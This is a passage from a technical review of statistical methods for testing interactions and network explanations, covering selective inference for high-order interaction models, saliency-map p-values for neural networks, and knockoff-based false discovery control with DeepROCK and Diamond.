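Dependent observations also produce false positives. Suppose each patient contributes five records with a correlation of 0.5, and the features do not change between records. The variance of an estimated effect is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times what it would be if the records were independent. A test that treats the records as independent gives about 26% false positives instead of 5%, even for a pair chosen in advance. Splitting the records at random adds to the problem, because the same patients end up in both halves. The analyst has to split the data by patient and compute standard errors that treat each patient, not each record, as the independent unit.

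## Selective tests for interaction terms and network explanations

The polyhedral method works when a manageable list of inequalities describes the selection. Searching over products of many features makes the list far too long, and a neural network's choices depend on its input through many layers of calculation. Researchers have found workable tests for both situations. The regression tests, used for products of features, treat the outcomes as random and support conclusions about the data source, while the network tests treat a new input as random and check whether a region that the network highlights in it contains more than noise.

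### Products chosen from an enormous list

With 5,000 features, there are about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ possible terms containing one to five features. *An Efficient Post-Selection Inference on High-Order Interaction Models* (Suzumura, Tsuda and colleagues, 2015) shows how to apply the polyhedral method of Lee and colleagues to this many terms.

The analyst codes every feature on a scale from 0 (the property is absent) to 1 (it is present). Body mass index, for example, becomes 0 below 15, 1 above 30 and (BMI − 15)/15 in between. A product of features then measures how far several properties occur together. The analyst scores each term by |Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ|, where xᵢ is the term's value for person i and yᵢ is that person's outcome, and fits a linear regression on only the k terms with the highest scores.

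The selection event is that each of the k selected terms scored at least as high as every unselected term. If there are D terms in total, describing this event takes 2k(D − k) + k linear inequalities in the outcomes. With 100 features, products of up to three features, and k = 10, that is about 3.3 million inequalities.

Suzumura and colleagues avoid checking most interaction terms by arranging them in a tree. Each step down the tree adds one feature, so x₁ leads to x₁x₂, which leads to x₁x₂x₃. Since no feature exceeds 1, multiplying by another feature cannot increase a term's value for any patient. Suppose five patients carry mutation A, and their outcomes are 3, 2, 1, −1 and −2. Any combination of A with other mutations can occur only among these five patients, so its score cannot exceed 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. If the search has already found k terms with scores above 6, it can skip everything below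 A in the tree.

The test uses the same idea. The inequalities affect the p-value only through the lower and upper limits they place on the estimated coefficient. At each node of the tree, the algorithm bounds how tight a limit any term further down could impose. If that bound is no tighter than the tightest limit found so far, the algorithm skips the branch. Suzumura and colleagues prove that the skipped inequalities do not affect the p-value, so it remains exact.

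In simulated data with 5,000 features and 90% of values equal to zero, the algorithm needed to visit only about 250,000 of the 2.6 × 10¹⁶ terms, which took about a second. With 70% zeros, it took about four seconds. Skipping terms works best when properties are rare, because few people then have any particular combination of them.

When the simulated outcomes were pure noise, the selective test and data splitting both kept false positives at 5%, while an ordinary regression test of the selected terms did not. When a single three-way product affected the outcome, the selective test found it more often than splitting in almost every setting. Suzumura and colleagues also used five public datasets, with 1,000 rows from each and the 30 highest-scoring terms. The selective test found 77 significant terms in total and splitting found 43. Nobody knows which of these terms are real, so the higher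 count shows greater power only if both methods control their errors on these data too.

### A more powerful version, applied to HIV

Das, Duy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fast and More Powerful Selective Inference for Sparse High-order Interaction Model* that the polyhedral method conditions on more than it has to. To describe the selection with a single set of inequalities, the method also fixes facts such as the signs of the selected coefficients, which reduces power. They write that a 2017 method by Suzumura and others, which adds interaction terms to the model one at a time, has the same weakness.

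Conditioning on the sign of a test statistic can double the p-value. Suppose an analyst runs a test whenever |z| exceeds 2, and observes z = 2.5. Das and colleagues compute a two-sided p-value by doubling the smaller tail probability. If the analyst conditions only on |z| exceeding 2, the comparison includes values above 2 and below −2, and the p-value is 0.27. If the analyst also conditions on the sign of z, the comparison includes only values above 2, and the p-value rises to 2 × 0.0062/0.0228, or 0.55.

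To remove the extra conditions, Das and colleagues consider a whole line of possible outcomes:

y(τ) = q + bτ

Here τ is the value of the estimated coefficient, b is a fixed vector that describes how the outcomes change with τ, and q is the part of the data that is independent of the estimate. As τ changes, the lasso's coefficients change linearly until a selected coefficient reaches zero or a new term enters the model. The algorithm calculates the value of τ at which this next happens, moves there and repeats. It uses a tree search to find the next term to enter without checking every candidate. It keeps every interval of τ on which the lasso selects the same terms as in the observed data. The p-value comes from a normal distribution restricted to all of these intervals, whereas the polyhedral method uses only the one that contains the observed estimate.

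Das and colleagues applied the new method to drug resistance in HIV-1, which often depends on several mutations together. They used data on ten drugs from the Stanford HIV Drug Resistance Database and kept the 30 most common mutations for each drug. They then repeatedly drew random subsamples with five mutations and 100, 200 or 300 observations, and compared the new method with the polyhedral one. They concluded from the p-values and the lengths of the confidence intervals that the new method is more powerful. The experiment doesn't establish that any particular combination of mutations causes resistance. In simulations, the new method also found more of the true terms than the polyhedral method or data splitting, and all three kept false positives at 5%.

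Thirty mutations have 1,073,741,823 possible combinations. For one drug, D4T, tracing the line for one coefficient averaged 240 seconds for a single mutation and about 80 seconds for a product of two or three. These times include the search over all combinations, although no product of more than three mutations entered the model. When Das and colleagues ran the computation without skipping branches, it took more than a day once they allowed combinations of eight mutations.

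### A significant product may not be an interaction

In both methods, the final regression can contain the product x₂x₆ without containing x₂ or x₆. The product's coefficient then also reflects the main effects. Suppose the outcome is x₂ + x₆, and the two features are independent and each equals 1 with probability 1/2. The average outcome is 2 when both features are present and 2/3 otherwise. A regression on a constant and the product therefore gives the product a coefficient of 4/3, although the four-cell contrast is zero.

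A selective test would be right to find this coefficient significant, because the null hypothesis is about the coefficient in the selected model, whatever that model leaves out. But the result is not evidence against additivity. The simulations do not show this problem because they measured false positives on data in which no feature had any effect.

Suzumura and colleagues do not require main effects because scientists often look for strong combinations of features that show no association with the outcome individually, and a rule that admits only products of already selected features would miss them. An analyst can keep the same search but add to the final regression every feature that occurs in a selected product, along with any lower-order products, and then test the coefficient in this larger model. The polyhedral result still applies, because it covers any weighted sum of the outcomes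 whose weights depend only on the selection.

### Testing a product after fitting an additive model

In *Reluctant Interaction Inference after Additive Modeling*, Huang, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025) first fit an additive model of main effects that contains only some of the features, then test whether adding the product of two features improves it. Their five-step method is "reluctant" because it keeps the additive model unless there is good evidence for an interaction.

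1. Expand each feature into a few spline terms, and draw random noise ω that is independent of the data.
2. Choose the coefficients β that minimise

   ½‖y − Ψβ‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ‖βⱼ‖ − ωᵀβ

   where Ψ contains all the spline terms, βⱼ contains the coefficients of the curve for feature j, and λⱼ sets the strength of the penalty.
3. Record which features have a curve that is not zero, and use this set M to list the pairs to test. One option is every pair with at least one feature in M.
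4. For each pair, regress the original outcomes on the selected curves and the product xⱼxₖ, using all the data.
5. Calculate a p-value for the product's coefficient, conditional on the selection in step 3.

Step 2 is a group lasso with added noise. An ordinary lasso penalises each coefficient separately, while the group lasso penalises the length of the whole vector βⱼ, so a feature's curve enters or leaves the model as a unit. Huang and colleagues also add a small penalty that makes the solution unique.

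A parameter r controls the amount of noise. The noise has the same effect on the selection as adding an independent error with variance σ²(1 − r)/r to each outcome, where σ² is the variance of the noise already in the outcomes. At r = 0.9, the standard deviation of the added error is one third of σ, and the selection uses roughly as much information as it would with 90% of the data. But the test in step 4 uses the original outcomes of every observation, while data splitting would leave only the remaining 10% for the test.

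The added noise also makes the conditional distribution easier to calculate. The polyhedral method does not apply to a group lasso because the selection event has curved boundaries. But given the data, each solution of the noisy problem corresponds to exactly one value of ω, whose distribution the analyst knows. Huang and colleagues use this correspondence to derive the joint distribution of the solution and the estimates. To simplify the calculation, they also condition on further quantities, including the direction of each selected βⱼ. The selection event then requires only that every selected βⱼ has positive length. They approximate the remaining integral, so their p-values are approximate, unlike those of Das and colleagues.

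### How the reluctant test performed

Huang and colleagues compared the method with two alternatives. One is a naive test, which treats the selected curves as if the analyst had chosen them before seeing the data. The other is data splitting, which uses 90% of the observations to choose the curves and the other 10% to test them. Each simulated dataset had 200 observations of 20 features. Three features had main effects, and in most settings five randomly chosen pairs interacted.

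To check validity, they calculated pivots. A pivot is the probability of getting an estimate no larger than the observed one, under the distribution the method assumes and with the true coefficient plugged in. If the assumed distribution is correct, pivots spread evenly between 0 and 1. The new method's pivots did so in all settings. The naive test's pivots were uneven, and became more so with more noise or stronger correlation between features.

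Data splitting gave uniform pivots in most settings but failed when the interactions were strong or numerous. A 90/10 split of 200 observations leaves 20 for the test. Each selected curve has two coefficients, so a model with ten curves and one product term has 21 coefficients, too many to estimate from 20 observations.

The new method's confidence intervals were consistently shorter than those from splitting and only slightly longer than the invalid naive ones. The 90/10 split used for comparison is a poor choice for anyone mainly interested in the test, but Huang and colleagues also varied the proportion in one setting, and the new method's intervals were still shorter on average than those from a corresponding split.

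They measured accuracy with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported interactions that are real) and recall (the share of real interactions that the method reports). The new method scored about as well as the alternatives or better, except when the features with main effects were uncorrelated with the others. In that case, choosing the curves first did not distort the naive test, which scored higher.

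These scores depend on what counts as a real interaction. Huang and colleagues counted a pair as interacting if its product had a coefficient of at least 0.1 in absolute value in a model with the selected curves and no other products. When features are correlated, a pair can meet this threshold because its product correlates with another pair's interaction, or with a main effect that the curves fit badly. One of the true main effects was a sine wave covering about 80% of a cycle, which a curve with two coefficients cannot fit closely.

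Huang and colleagues looked for interactions that affect flight arrival delays. Their data covered 7,358 flights that left New York's JFK airport in January 2024, with 16 features of the flight, the aircraft and the weather. They analysed a random sample of 735 flights and treated an interaction found there as real if it was also significant in the remaining flights.

| Flight delays | Naive test | Reluctant test |
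|---|---|---|
| Interactions reported | 10 | 13 |
| Also significant in the remaining flights | 4 | 8 |
| Precision | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Recall | 0.13 | 0.31 |

The reluctant test also did better in 500 repetitions with new random samples. The comparison did not include data splitting on the flight data. The result is encouraging, but the check is easier than it looks because flights that leave in the same storm probably have related delays, and a random division puts some of them in each part. Data from another month would be a harder test.

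The five reported interactions that failed the check are also unsurprising, because the method corrects for choosing the curves but not for testing many pairs. If five of the 16 features enter the additive model, 65 pairs contain at least one of them. Huang and colleagues used a significance level of 10%, so six or seven pairs would be significant on average even if no features interacted. An analyst who wants to make a firm claim about a particular pair should apply a Bonferroni correction to these p-values.

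The method also assumes normally distributed noise in the outcomes, so it suits a measurement such as clotting time better than a record of whether a patient bled. Huang and colleagues leave other kinds of outcome to future work.

### Testing a region that a network highlights

Some of the researchers who developed the tree searches, including Ichiro Takeuchi, have extended conditional tests to explanations of neural networks. Duy and others began in 2022 with networks that divide an image into segments. *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi, 2023) deals with saliency maps, which score each pixel by its influence on a network's output. The salient region is all pixels whose score reaches a chosen threshold.

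They describe an image as a fixed but unknown signal plus noise:

X = s + ε, where ε is normal with variance σ²

The noise is independent from pixel to pixel, and the analyst knows its variance or estimates it from other data. A second image serves as a reference, such as a scan of a healthy person when the first image is a brain scan of a possible patient. The main null hypothesis is that the average signal in the salient region is the same in both images, and the test statistic is the difference in the region's average brightness between them. A stricter null hypothesis is that the signals are equal at every pixel of the region.

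An ordinary test ignores that the network selected the region using the same image. If bright pixels tend to raise the saliency score, the network will select places where the noise happens to be high, and the region will look unusually bright even when the two signals are identical. Miwa and colleagues therefore compare the observed difference only with differences from images in which the network would have highlighted the same region.

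Conditioning restricts the search for these images to a single line, so there is no need to run the network on every possible image. Position on the line is given by z, the difference in average brightness. Increasing z brightens the region in the patient's scan and darkens it by the same amount in the reference scan, while every other pixel stays the same. The remaining task is to find the values of z for which the network highlights the observed region.

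The answer is computable because many networks are piecewise linear. Convolutions and sums are linear, and ReLU and max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, switch between linear formulas. Each pixel's saliency score is therefore a linear function of z until some part of the network switches. Suppose a pixel's score is 1 + 2z for z between 0 and 3, and the threshold is 4. The pixel then belongs to the salient region for z between 1.5 and 3. Repeating this calculation for every pixel and every linear piece gives all the intervals of z on which the salient region is exactly the observed one. A normal distribution restricted to those intervals gives the p-value.

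A large network has too many pieces to write down by hand. Miwa and colleagues make each layer calculate the range of z for which its current formula holds and pass that range on with its output. The overlap of all the ranges shows how far the algorithm can move before any formula changes. They implemented this in Keras, a library for building networks, so a new architecture does not need its own derivation. The Python package si4onnx provides selective tests for networks saved in ONNX, a common file format for trained models.

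In simulations with noise-only images of 64 to 4,096 pixels, the method kept false positives at 5%, while the ordinary test did not. A Bonferroni correction also controlled false positives, but it had the least power of the valid methods because it corrects for every possible region, and a 256-pixel image has 2²⁵⁶ of them.

Miwa and colleagues then tried brain scans with and without tumours. In one scan without a tumour, the network still highlighted a region. The ordinary p-value for that region was 0.00 after rounding, while the selective p-value was 0.43. In other words, if the signals were equal and the network had highlighted this region, a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise 43% of the time. They give further examples for both null hypotheses:

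| Scan | Null hypothesis | Ordinary p-value | Selective p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tumour | Equal average in the region | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Tumour | Equal average in the region | 0.00 | 0.0002 |
| No tumour | Equal at every pixel | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| Tumour | Equal at every pixel | 0.00 | 0.0015 |

The null hypothesis is about the brightness of the scans, and the network only determines which region to test, so the test does not show whether the network relied on that region. Nor does a p-value of 0.43 show that the patient is healthy. A small p-value does not necessarily indicate a tumour, because two healthy brains differ in anatomy and their signals may therefore differ in the region. The examples are individual scans, which are too few to estimate how often this happens.

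### Graph networks and brain recordings

Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference*, removed the need for a reference. They studied graph neural networks, which take nodes and the connections between them as input, and in which each node's values influence those of its neighbours. They applied the test to electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp. They divided each one-second recording from 28 sensors into ten time segments, giving a graph of 280 nodes, and connected neighbouring sensors and consecutive segments.

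The saliency map assigns each node a score from 0 to 1. In the experiments, nodes above 0.7 formed the salient part and nodes at or below 0.3 formed the non-salient part. The null hypothesis is that the average signal is the same in both parts of the recording. This network is also piecewise linear, so the remaining steps are the same as for images. The noise may be correlated between nodes, but the basic method requires known covariances.

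In simulations, the test kept false positives at the intended 5% with both independent and correlated noise. The real recordings came from an experiment in which certain visual stimuli cause a known shift in voltage. Nishino and colleagues trained the network on 15 participants and tested it on recordings from 40 others. They estimated the noise covariances from 520 recordings per participant that they expected to show little or no shift, and left those recordings out of the test. The selective p-values were generally small for recordings with the shift and large for those without it, while the ordinary p-values tended to be small for both.

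The method does not apply directly to some networks. Nishino and colleagues note that piecewise linear functions can approximate a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, as closely as desired, but that parts of graph transformer networks are much harder to handle. Larger networks and inputs also require more computation because they increase the number of pieces.

They also argue that an analyst must use the same data twice, because a saliency map explains one input and there is no second copy of it to test. Under their own noise model, however, the analyst could use data thinning to split a single recording, run the network on one part, and test the highlighted nodes on the other. The network would then receive a noisier recording and might highlight different nodes.

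### A fixed network and a noise model

Both network tests rest on two assumptions. The first is that the network is fixed before the test input arrives, though it can have been trained in any way. Nishino and colleagues stress that their error guarantee holds even if the training data were full of mistakes, because the test uses the network only as a rule for choosing nodes. A badly trained network may choose useless nodes, but the p-value is still valid.

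If the tested image was also part of the training data, the guarantee no longer follows, because different noise in that image would have produced a slightly different network. The calculation along the line does not account for this. The same problem arises if the network keeps learning from the inputs the analyst tests it on.

The second assumption is the noise model for the inputs. Nishino and colleagues found that false positives stayed close to 5% when the noise distribution was moderately different from normal. Errors in the assumed variance or correlations could matter more. For instance, neighbouring pixels in a scan often have correlated noise, which makes the average of a region vary more than a model with independent noise predicts. For a table of patient records, it is often unclear what the noise would be. A patient either takes drug A or does not, so adding normal noise to that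 entry makes little sense.

The error rate also has a narrower meaning here than in the regression tests. It is the rate of errors across repeated draws of noise, with the underlying signals and the network held fixed. It does not measure the share of patients for whom the explanation is wrong, or how a network from another training run would behave.

### What a test for a pair inside a network would need

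None of these methods gives a selective p-value for a pair of features found inside a trained network. The saliency tests do not extend directly from regions to pairs, because they test weighted sums of input values, such as the average brightness of a region, while an interaction is a property of the function that maps inputs to outputs. Some interaction scores, such as those from Neural Interaction Detection, use only the network's weights, so noise in a new input cannot change which pair has the highest score.

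For a claim about one network, this is not a serious gap, because the analyst can compute contrasts directly and split the inputs.

The gap matters more for a claim about the data source. The selection event is now that training on these outcomes produces a network in which drugs A and B have the highest score. To condition on it, the analyst would have to know which other outcomes would have led to the same pair. Das and colleagues can trace this for the lasso because its solution is a piecewise linear function of the outcomes. Training a neural network involves thousands of small updates from a random starting point, and nobody has a comparable description of how the final weights depend on the outcomes.

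An analyst could approximate such a test by brute force. If the outcomes are normal with known variance, the analyst would generate outcomes y(τ) at several hundred values of τ, retrain the network on each with the same random seed, and record the values at which A and B still rank first. The test would then use a normal distribution restricted to those values. This would take as much computation as the additive-model bootstrap, and a coarse set of values might miss short intervals where the selection changes.

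Combining two existing methods is more practical. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether drugs A and B interact in their effect on clotting time. The analyst divides the patients into two halves, trains the network on the first half and takes the pair it scores highest. The analyst then applies the reluctant test to the second half, with that pair as the only candidate. The split accounts for using the network to search for a pair, and the conditional p-value accounts for choosing the additive curves in the second half.

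## Controlling false discoveries over all pairs with knockoffs

Knockoffs let a researcher estimate the false discovery rate in a list of interacting pairs from a single training run, without p-values. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, by contrast, needs a valid p-value for every pair, and computing these for a neural network's scores with the additive-model bootstrap takes many training runs. Knockoffs are artificial features that copy the dependence among the original features but carry no further information about the outcome. Any interaction that involves a knockoff is false, so the researcher can use the number of such interactions with high scores to estimate how many high-scoring pairs of original features are also false.

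### The knockoff filter for single features

The analyst generates one knockoff X̃ⱼ for each feature Xⱼ. The knockoffs must meet two conditions:

1. **Exchangeability:** swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
2. **Independence:** given the original features, the knockoffs are independent of the outcome. The analyst ensures this by generating them without looking at the outcomes.

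Shuffling each column does not usually give valid knockoffs. Suppose x₁ affects bleeding, while x₂ has no effect but is correlated with x₁. A fitted model may give x₂ some weight as a stand-in for x₁. A shuffled copy of x₂ is no longer correlated with x₁, so it gets less weight, and x₂ looks important by comparison. A valid knockoff of x₂ has the same correlation with x₁ as x₂ does, so the model is equally likely to use either as a stand-in.

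For normally distributed features with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, there is an explicit construction:

X̃ | X ~ N(X − DΣ⁻¹X, 2D − DΣ⁻¹D)

where D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries sⱼ. Each knockoff then has the same covariance with the other features as its original has, and its covariance with the original is the original's variance minus sⱼ. Larger values of sⱼ make the two easier to tell apart, but correlation limits them. For two standard normal features with correlation 0.9 and the same s for both, s cannot exceed 0.2, so each knockoff has a correlation of at least 0.8 with its original. The method then has little power to separate them.

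Next, the analyst trains a model on the features and knockoffs together, measures the importance of each column, and computes

Wⱼ = (importance of Xⱼ) − (importance of X̃ⱼ)

If Xⱼ carries no information about the outcome beyond the other features, Wⱼ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with Wⱼ ≤ −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant features have Wⱼ ≥ t. The filter finds the smallest t for which

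(1 + number with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

and reports every feature with Wⱼ ≥ t. If 40 features reach t and three fall at or below −t, the estimated false discovery rate is 4/40, or 0.1. Because of the added 1, the filter at q = 0.1 reports either no features or at least ten.

The original 2015 version of knockoffs required a linear model with normal noise and more observations than features (*Gradient boosting with knockoff filters*). *Panning for Gold* (2016) introduced model-X knockoffs, which work with neural networks because they assume nothing about how the outcome depends on the features. But the analyst has to know the joint distribution of the features.

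### Counting false pairs

Thirty features and their knockoffs make 60 columns. Leaving out the 30 pairs that join a feature to its own knockoff, there are 1,740 pairs: 435 with two original features, 870 with one knockoff and 435 with two. For a given cut-off, let R be the number of original pairs that pass it, M the number of mixed pairs and B the number of pairs with two knockoffs. Lu, in *Error-controlled interaction discovery in generic machine learning models*, estimates the false discovery rate as

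(M − B) / R

The formula comes from a 2012 method for finding linked protein fragments. It assumes that an irrelevant feature and its knockoff are equally likely to produce a high score. If neither feature in an original pair is relevant, replacing the first, the second or both with knockoffs gives three more pairs that are equally likely to pass. So if B pairs of knockoffs pass, about B false original pairs and 2B mixed pairs probably pass too.

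If one feature is relevant and the other is not, only the irrelevant one has a knockoff that behaves like it, so each false original pair corresponds to one mixed pair. The M − 2B mixed pairs not yet accounted for therefore add about M − 2B false pairs, which brings the estimated total to B + (M − 2B) = M − B. If 20 original pairs, five mixed pairs and one pair of knockoffs pass the cut-off, about four of the 20 are false, and the estimated proportion of false pairs is 0.2.

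This derivation leaves out pairs in which both features are relevant but do not interact. Suppose drugs A and B each raise the risk of bleeding and their effects are additive. Neither drug's knockoff has a comparable effect, so no knockoff pair matches A and B. The estimate can account for such pairs only if the interaction score ignores main effects.

### DeepROCK and Diamond

Chen, Noble and Lu (2023), in *DeepROCK*, applied this count to neural networks. They join each feature to its knockoff in an extra first layer, which computes

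Fⱼ = zⱼxⱼ + z̃ⱼx̃ⱼ

An ordinary feedforward network then predicts the outcome from F₁, …, F_p. The two weights start out equal, but if a feature is relevant, its weight should grow larger than its knockoff's during training. In simulations, this layer greatly increased the number of true interactions found.

Chen and colleagues developed the approach into Diamond, which also works with other kinds of model. They posted it as a preprint in 2024, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in September 2025. Diamond has five steps:

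1. Generate a knockoff for every feature without using the outcomes.
2. Train a model on the features and knockoffs together.
3. Compute an importance score for every column and an interaction score for every pair.
4. Remove from each interaction score the part that the two single-column scores predict.
5. Find the lowest cut-off at which (M − B)/R is at most q, and report the original pairs above it.

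For neural networks, the default score in step 3 is similar to Integrated Hessians and averages over baselines drawn from the data. Chen and colleagues also tried Integrated Hessians and a score computed from the network's weights.

Step 4 is necessary because raw scores also reflect main effects. Pairs of individually important features pass the cut-off while most knockoff pairs stay below it, so M − B is too small and the method reports false interactions as reliable. In the simulations with raw scores, both DeepROCK and Diamond exceeded the target false discovery rate.

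### Non-additivity distillation

To correct the scores, Chen and colleagues model the raw score eᵢⱼ of a pair as

eᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ + gᵢ(eᵢ) + gⱼ(eⱼ) + b(Iᵢⱼ) + εᵢⱼ

Here eᵢ and eⱼ are the importance scores of the two columns, gᵢ and gⱼ are curves, and Iᵢⱼ records which two columns form the pair. The function b allows for columns whose scores tend to be high or low whatever the outcome, ε is noise, and sᵢⱼ is the interaction they want to isolate. They fit a GAM to the scores of all pairs by minimising

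Σ wᵢⱼ [eᵢⱼ − gᵢ(eᵢ) − gⱼ(eⱼ) − b(Iᵢⱼ)]²

and use the residual as the distilled score. The weights wᵢⱼ come from a logistic regression that relates the two importance scores to whether the pair contains a knockoff. Their purpose is to make the fit concentrate on pairs of individually important features.

For example, suppose a pair of strong features has a raw score of 0.90, and the GAM predicts 0.85 from their separate importance. The pair's distilled score is the difference, 0.05. A pair of weaker features with a raw score of 0.40 and a prediction of 0.10 has a distilled score of 0.30, so it now ranks higher.

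DeepROCK used a simpler correction, dividing the absolute pair score by √|eᵢeⱼ|. This can exaggerate tiny scores. If both features have an importance of 0.01, a pair score of 0.01 becomes 1. DeepROCK also divided M − B by the number of pairs above the cut-off, including those with knockoffs, which makes its rule less strict than Diamond's for the same scores. In the example with 20, five and one pairs, it gives 4/26, or 0.15, instead of 0.2.

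Distillation removes main effects completely only if their contribution to the score is itself additive. Take two features and their knockoffs, and compute the four-cell contrast of the interaction scores:

e(xᵢ,xⱼ) − e(xᵢ,x̃ⱼ) − e(x̃ᵢ,xⱼ) + e(x̃ᵢ,x̃ⱼ)

Subtracting an additive fit cannot change this contrast. For the score based on network weights, the contrast equals c(zᵢ − z̃ᵢ)(zⱼ − z̃ⱼ), where c depends on the later layers. With weights of 1 for the features and 0.1 for the knockoffs, it is 0.81c before and after distillation. As with Neural Interaction Detection, c can differ from zero even when the network computes an additive function, so two important features could still have a higher score than the mixed pairs. Experiments would be needed to show how much this matters in practice.

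### Results on simulated data

Chen and colleagues tested Diamond on the ten synthetic functions that Tsang and colleagues had used. Each dataset had 20,000 samples, half for training and half for testing, and 30 features drawn from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Only ten of the features affected the outcome. Chen and colleagues counted a three-way interaction as three interacting pairs. They repeated each experiment 20 times with new data, knockoffs and networks, at a target false discovery rate of 0.2.

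On average, Diamond kept the false discovery rate below the target with every type of model, including feedforward networks, a transformer for tabular data, tree ensembles and factorisation machines, which model pairwise products directly. It found the most true interactions with the feedforward network and the transformer, and fewer with a convolutional network, which detects local patterns and so suits images better than tables. Four ways of generating knockoffs gave similar results, as did the three interaction scores. The weight-based score therefore did not cause too many false discoveries here, despite its possible bias.

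Three alternative methods failed to control the false discovery rate. Two computed permutation p-values with a procedure designed for neural networks. One then applied Benjamini–Hochberg, and the other applied Benjamini–Yekutieli, a stricter version that allows any dependence between tests. Since the stricter version also failed, dependence between the tests cannot explain the problem, and the p-values were probably too small.

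The third alternative estimated a false discovery rate for each feature and gave each pair the larger of its two features' rates. This method cannot distinguish a pair that interacts from a pair with two strong main effects, because both features are relevant in either case.

Chen and colleagues also tested Diamond with deliberately poor knockoffs, made by shuffling each column. The false discovery rate stayed below the target, although Diamond found fewer interactions. This is weak support for their conclusion that the method is robust to invalid knockoffs, because the simulated features appear to be independent, and a shuffled column is very nearly a valid knockoff for independent features.

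For the same reason, the main simulations leave out the hardest part of the problem, which is strong correlation between features. Suppose the outcome depends on x₁x₃, and x₂ is almost a copy of x₁. A network might use x₂ in place of x₁ and learn a false interaction between x₂ and x₃. A valid knockoff of x₂ could produce the same kind of error, which would alert the analyst, but a shuffled column could not. A convincing test would use strongly correlated features and measure how the false discovery rate changes as the knockoffs get worse.

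### Applications to biology and medicine

Both methods were used to look for interactions between transcription factors in fruit fly embryos. The data included measurements of 23 transcription factors and 13 chemical modifications of the proteins that package DNA, for 7,809 DNA sequences. The outcome was whether a sequence acted as an enhancer, meaning that it switched on a gene in a particular pattern. A second dataset contained clinical measurements of 14,407 people in the United States from 1971 to 1974, of whom 4,785 had died by 1992.

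Chen, Noble and Lu compared the pairs that DeepROCK reported at a target of 0.1 with earlier biological and medical findings:

| DeepROCK result | Weight-based score | Derivative-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Fly embryos: pairs reported | 17 | 14 |
| On a list of well-known interactions | 9 | 7 |
| Others in a database of experiments | 3 | 4 |
| Mortality: pairs reported | 7 | 12 |
| Supported by medical literature | 6 | 10 |

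In the fly data, five of the 17 pairs and three of the 14 had no direct support. If all of these were false, 29% and 21% of the discoveries would be errors, well above 10%. Some may be real, since the list and the database are probably incomplete. But evidence that two proteins interact biologically does not establish that their effects on enhancer activity are non-additive.

When Chen and colleagues used Diamond with a feedforward network or tree ensembles, three of the top five pairs were on the list of known interactions. With a factorisation machine, four of the top five were. The permutation method with Benjamini–Hochberg had none in its top five. One Diamond pair, Snail and Twist, was not on the list but is supported by other evidence. Snail represses genes that Twist activates, and the two proteins compete for similar binding sites. In the network, high levels of Twist reduced the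 contribution of Snail.

Chen and colleagues attribute the unsupported pairs to "transitive effects". If A interacts with B, and B with C, they expect a high score for A and C too. But under their own definition, A and C need not interact. In x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, both x₁ and x₃ interact with x₂, but the contrast between x₁ and x₃ is zero, so reporting that pair would be a false discovery. Such an explanation is also easy to find after the fact, because proteins such as Twist have many known partners.

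For mortality, three of Diamond's top ten pairs had direct support in the literature. They included sex with sedimentation rate (a blood test for inflammation) and blood urea nitrogen with creatinine (two measures of kidney function). High urea nitrogen raised the predicted risk more when creatinine was above a certain level. The share of supported pairs was lower than for DeepROCK, perhaps partly because the standard was stricter. For DeepROCK, Chen, Noble and Lu defended the pair of urea nitrogen and potassium by combining two separate findings about kidney disease. For Diamond, Chen and colleagues listed the same pair among those without direct support.

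### What the guarantee covers

For single features, the filter provably keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below q at any sample size, if the analyst knows the distribution of the features and generates valid knockoffs. For pairs, Chen and colleagues derive an estimate of the number of false discoveries and test it in simulations, but they do not prove that the resulting procedure controls the false discovery rate.

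The proof for single features does not carry over directly to pairs. It relies on the signs of W behaving like independent coin flips for irrelevant features. With 30 features, each belongs to 29 original pairs, so swapping one feature with its knockoff can change 29 scores together. Swapping a feature that has a main effect also changes the relation between the data and the outcome, even when the feature does not interact with anything. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate in Transformational Sparsity* (2021) describes a variant of knockoffs for which exchangeability also fails in part, so the usual symmetry proof does not apply.

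The pair estimate also lacks the added 1. If one original pair passes the cut-off and no knockoff pair does, the estimate is zero, and Diamond can report that pair at any target. With few discoveries, the estimate may be low only because no knockoff pair happened to score highly.

Even for single features, the guarantee depends on the model of the feature distribution. *Transfer Learning in Genome-Wide Association Studies with Knockoffs* notes that algorithms exist to construct knockoffs for normal distributions and hidden Markov models, and that others construct approximate knockoffs when the distribution is unknown. For patient records, the knockoff for drug B has to reproduce how doctors prescribe drug B alongside drug A and every recorded condition.

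*Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) measures the effect of a wrong model by comparing the assumed distribution of each feature, given the others, with the true one. If the two differ noticeably for even one feature, some selection method that would control the false discovery rate under the assumed distribution fails to control it under the true one. This is a worst-case result, so a particular method may still work well. *ARK* (2023) studies the error rates of knockoffs built from an estimated or wrong distribution. Both papers' results concern feature selection, so Diamond would need a similar analysis for pairs.

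The list of discoveries can also change between runs because the knockoffs are random. *Grace-AKO* describes one remedy, which is to combine the results from several sets of knockoffs.

Another limit is that Diamond has to train a new network, because a network that a hospital or laboratory already uses has no inputs for knockoffs. For the 36 fly features, the new network has 72 inputs, half of which are knockoffs. The results are best read as candidate interactions in the data source, and a claim about the network already in use still requires computing the contrast in that network.

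Knockoffs do not correct a poor choice of scale either. If the analyst scores probabilities, Diamond may correctly detect an interaction that disappears on the log-odds scale.

The false discovery rate applies to a whole list of interactions, in which the top pair may be almost certain and the last one very doubtful. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *New tool interrogates machine learning models to uncover disease-leading biomarker interactions* instead describes the rate as the odds that an interaction is wrong.

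### Knockoffs for features inside a language model

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, November 2025) applied knockoffs to a language model's internal features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any input. Researchers often interpret these features as concepts, but with thousands of them, some will correlate with almost any label by chance.

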